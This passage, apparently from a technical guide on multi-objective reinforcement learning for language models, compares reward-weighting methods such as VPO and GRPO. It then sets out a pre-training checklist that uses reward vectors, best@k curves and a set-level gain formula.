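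Lu and Jiang's method raises a component's weight whenever its covariance drops below a chosen level. At the highest level they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics task improved from 0.358 to 0.435, but responses were somewhat longer. The method did not prevent the summarisation collapse.

None of these runs rewarded sets of answers. In principle, a set could include both a long, accurate answer and a short one, so no single response would have to trade accuracy for brevity. Nobody has tested whether VPO avoids interference in this way.

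### Checking the conditions before training

A designer can check most of these conditions on the untrained model, using about a hundred prompts and thirty or more answers to each.

1. Store the full reward vector of every answer and set the unreadable ones aside. Merge components that nearly always agree, and look for chains and gates that force agreement.
2. Calculate best@k under the target weighting. If the curve is flat, a larger pool has nothing to offer yet. If it keeps rising, as on the maze, the untrained model is itself a competitor at large pool sizes.
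3. For each prompt, calculate how much a specialised set could add:

   gain = average over w of [ max over y of w · r(y) ] − max over y of [ average over w of w · r(y) ]

In the four-answer example, the gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. It would be zero if one answer were best under every weighting. The gain measures disagreement within a prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cannot distort it as they distort a pooled correlation. To find out how many answers the gain requires, a designer can start with the best single answer and keep adding whichever answer raises the set-level reward most. In the example, the second answer provides half of the gain and the third provides the rest, so three slots are enough. The designer can then estimate how often the specialists appear, and test the multi-answer prompt at the same time. If an answer has probability q, a group of eight three-answer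 responses contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)²⁴. The next step is to run short pilots on the actual base model with GRPO, the best-of-k reward under fixed weights, and VPO. The 24 main runs of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues took roughly 15 GPU-hours each, so repeating each pilot two or three times is feasible at that scale. During the pilots, the designer can plot every component separately on held-out prompts and stop if one keeps falling from its peak. The finished models can then be compared with the untrained one at the pool size that the application will use.

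The third step can underestimate the benefit, because an untrained model may not yet produce the answers that would conflict. ToolRL, for example, would have scored very poorly on this test. If the gain is low, it therefore makes sense to start with the fixed-weight methods, which need less compute, and repeat the calculation on their outputs before ruling out a varied set.
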